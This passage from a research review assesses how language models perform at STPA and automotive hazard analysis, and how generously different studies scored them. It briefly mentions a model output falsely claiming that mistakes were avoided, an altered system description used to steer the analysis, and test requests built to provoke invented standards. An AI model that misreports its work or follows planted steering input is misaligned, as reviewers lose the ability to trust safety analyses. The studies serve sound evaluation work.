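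The test was small. Thomas tried one system and only the first part of STPA, and he used simple prompts because other people had proposed them. He did not develop or test prompts designed for STPA. His result applies to the ChatGPT of mid-2024, and he expected later versions to improve.

### What counts as a correct answer

The two studies can both be right, because they marked ChatGPT's answers differently. Thomas required answers to follow the form in the STPA handbook. Qi and colleagues accepted an answer if it had the same meaning for safety as the baseline, even if the wording and approach differed.

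In their one-off simplex results, Qi and colleagues counted "Failure of the sensor to detect an obstacle" as an unsafe control action because they matched it to the baseline's "no brake command". But the controller gives the brake command, and the sensor failure is one possible reason why it might not. In STPA, this item belongs in the next step, with the causal scenarios.

An engineer who starts from the missing brake command has to look for every reason the controller might not brake, including those where no part is broken, while one who starts from the sensor failure will probably ask for a better sensor.

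A marker as strict as Thomas would probably reject all four unsafe control actions from one-off simplex. Three of them were misclassifying the obstacle, a delay in making the decision, and the braking system failing to activate. None of them includes a command and the context that makes it dangerous. The same marker would also reject most of the human baseline, since its entries omit the controller and usually the context. Strict marking would therefore lower ChatGPT's score without showing that the human analysts did better.

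Looser marking can hide bigger errors. In the recurring simplex run for the electricity system, the experts asked about a command called "excess capacity demand", which requests extra capacity. ChatGPT seems to have read the phrase as meaning that demand is too high, and it listed ways that cutting consumers' load could go wrong, such as cutting too much or responding too late. Qi and colleagues say that five of its items generally agree with the experts' list. Both lists include doing too much and acting too late, but ChatGPT's items mostly concern a different command.

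Which standard is better depends on how engineers use the answers. A cause listed in the wrong place can still be a useful reminder if an expert will rewrite everything, but the form matters when the answer goes into the analysis unchanged, because later steps build on it.

### Other tests from 2023 to 2025

Diemert and Weber tested ChatGPT's judgement more than its ability to think of dangers. They wrote the candidate unsafe control actions for their water heater themselves, then asked ChatGPT whether each could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C. They asked 78 such questions across the three versions of the heater. ChatGPT included something correct and useful in 64% of its answers, but something incorrect in 59%. The share of words that were both correct and useful fell from about half for the simplest heater to 28% for the most complex.

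ChatGPT could give a correct answer with a wrong explanation. When asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water, it correctly said no, but wrongly explained that the valve doesn't affect the temperature of the outgoing water. Opening the valve lets in cold water, which cools the tank. An analyst who believed the explanation could overlook the danger of closing the valve while the heater is on.

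Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much higher scores in March 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on an aircraft's wheel brakes. People had already done the first two steps of STPA, and the model then wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 causal scenarios:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but not useful | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe control actions** | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| **Causal scenarios** | 49 | 1 | 0 |

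The figure for causal scenarios is too high. The analysis was of an aircraft's brakes, but the list of hazards in the prompt included some from other systems in the handbook. The model wrote 22 scenarios for these unrelated hazards, and the annotators marked all 22 correct and useful. In one scenario, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these marks by noting that a scenario may link to a hazard without linking to an unsafe control action. That is true in STPA, but the hazard still has to belong to the system under analysis. They themselves count a scenario as incorrect if it doesn't concern the system or its environment. Excluding the 22, at most 27 of the 50 scenarios were correct and useful.

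The score for unsafe control actions is more believable, since all 50 concerned the wheel brakes. However, the example comes from the published STPA handbook, and the authors acknowledge that the model may have seen it in training. People had also defined the hazards before the test began, and that was the step where ChatGPT had failed for Thomas.

When people don't do those first steps, the results look worse. Kaya and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out analyses on their own, using STPA and FRAM, a method that examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format. But both models failed to analyze the system as a whole or to build properly on their answers to earlier prompts. The second failure is especially damaging in STPA, where each unsafe control action should be traceable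 to a hazard and each hazard to a loss.

All of these results come from older language models, but they still show how much a score depends on the work people did beforehand and on how generously they marked the answers.

### Newer models on an industrial benchmark

More recent evidence comes from a related method, hazard analysis and risk assessment, which carmakers follow under the safety standard ISO 26262. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on it in *SAFARI*. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, has 3,000 cases from industrial projects, of which they used 1,000 for testing. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses. Every case concerns the same fault, a car producing drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary.

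The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, two versions each of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. These are far newer than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, though stronger models have come out since.

Each model had to describe the hazard and then rate how often the situation arises (exposure), how badly people could be hurt (severity), and how easily they could avoid the harm (controllability). A fixed table turns the three ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the later engineering has to be. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1, penalises missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. For comparison, they also wrote a few simple rules, such as rating severity from the difference in speed between the vehicles.

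| | Simple rules | Best model | Model set-ups that the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure** | 0.113 | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 |
| **Severity** | 0.444 | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 12 |
| **Controllability** | 0.145 | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 13 |
| **Safety level** | 0.171 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 5 |

The 18 set-ups are the nine models with two prompts each. Both prompts included three worked examples, and one also told the model to write out its reasoning, which often made the ratings worse. Across the models, the share of cases that needed a safety level but received none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. This is the more dangerous kind of mistake, because a fault without a safety level gets less protection.

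STPA doesn't require these ratings, so the scores can't tell us how well the same models would do at it. The hazard descriptions are closer to STPA. Here the models nearly always identified the people at risk, but on the logic connecting the situation to the hazardous event, no model scored above 0.200 out of 1. This fits badly with Wu and colleagues' own summary, in which they say the models generally do well at generating hazardous events. (Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, gave these scores, and they correlated strongly with engineers' ratings on a sample of 180 outputs.)

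The models often left out important context. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's version had a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. The slope and the distance affect whether the driver can stop in time. Whether a control action is unsafe also depends on context, so this weakness could well carry over to STPA.

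### Applying STPA to the analysis itself

One response to mistakes by both models and reviewers is to treat the whole analysis process as a system that can fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, Samuel Tetteh, Cody Fleming and colleagues do this by applying STPA to a tool that uses language models to write STPAs. Its controllers include the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on duty. The dangers they find include a model call that nobody logs, a report that goes out while errors remain, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

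They derive 29 principles from this. Eight cover the technical setup. One, for example, requires a record of the model version and settings used for every analysis, which would help with the problem of frequent updates. The other 21 cover how the model should write the analysis. For example, it should state its confidence, avoid inventing safety standards and make every requirement testable.

They tried the 21 principles on 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing a standard that doesn't exist. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, whereas general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. However, the principles forbid many of the failures the requests were designed to provoke. The improvement shows that the models followed specific instructions, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they found more of the real dangers.

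Another result from Tetteh and colleagues makes completeness look like a bigger problem. They gave five models the same instructions for analyzing the same three systems, including an automatic emergency brake. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Some of the extra items may be trivial or repetitive, but a team that used only one model would not know what the other would have added. No independent experts scored the analyses, so it is unclear which model's lists were better.

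They say that earlier work had never analysed the tool itself. Thomas made a start in 2024 but concentrated on the human reviewer. One unsafe control action he identified is the reviewer accepting wrong or incomplete results. This might happen because the model produces so much so quickly that the reviewer takes shortcuts, or because its output correctly lists the common mistakes but includes a false statement that they were avoided.

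Software can prevent only some of these problems. It can detect a missing type of unsafe control action or a vague phrase such as "timely", and it can block a report until someone fixes the error. It can't easily check whether a well-formed statement about the brakes is true. In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, an engineer can also override the block by writing a justification. The final check still has to come from a person who understands the system well enough to recognize the model's mistakes.

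### What engineers learn by doing the analysis

In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York, argues that the value of a safety analysis lies more in what people discover about the system while they work on it than in the documents they produce. He says nobody can judge this value from the finished document alone. He thinks engineers may be able to benefit from generative AI here but should be very cautious.

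If he is right, counting correct items leaves out much of what matters. A team could approve a model's excellent list of unsafe control actions and still know less about its own brakes than a team that wrote a mediocre list itself. The first team would then be less prepared for a design change or a subtle mistake by the model. Thomas noticed a similar difference in his comparison. People who get a hazard wrong often reread the handbook and understand the method better afterwards, while ChatGPT only corrected what he pointed out.

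The argument doesn't rule out using a model, though. Diemert and Weber found that checking ChatGPT's explanations made them think critically and often led to new insights, even when the explanations were wrong. The work can also be repetitive. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that analyzing a small system with 20 commands could involve 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios, and an engineer probably learns much less from the 300th scenario than from the third.

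Alexander's piece is a short opinion article, and none of the tests measured what the people involved learned. Researchers could measure this by having one team write an STPA and another review one written by a model, then asking both teams how the system would behave in situations that neither analysis covered.
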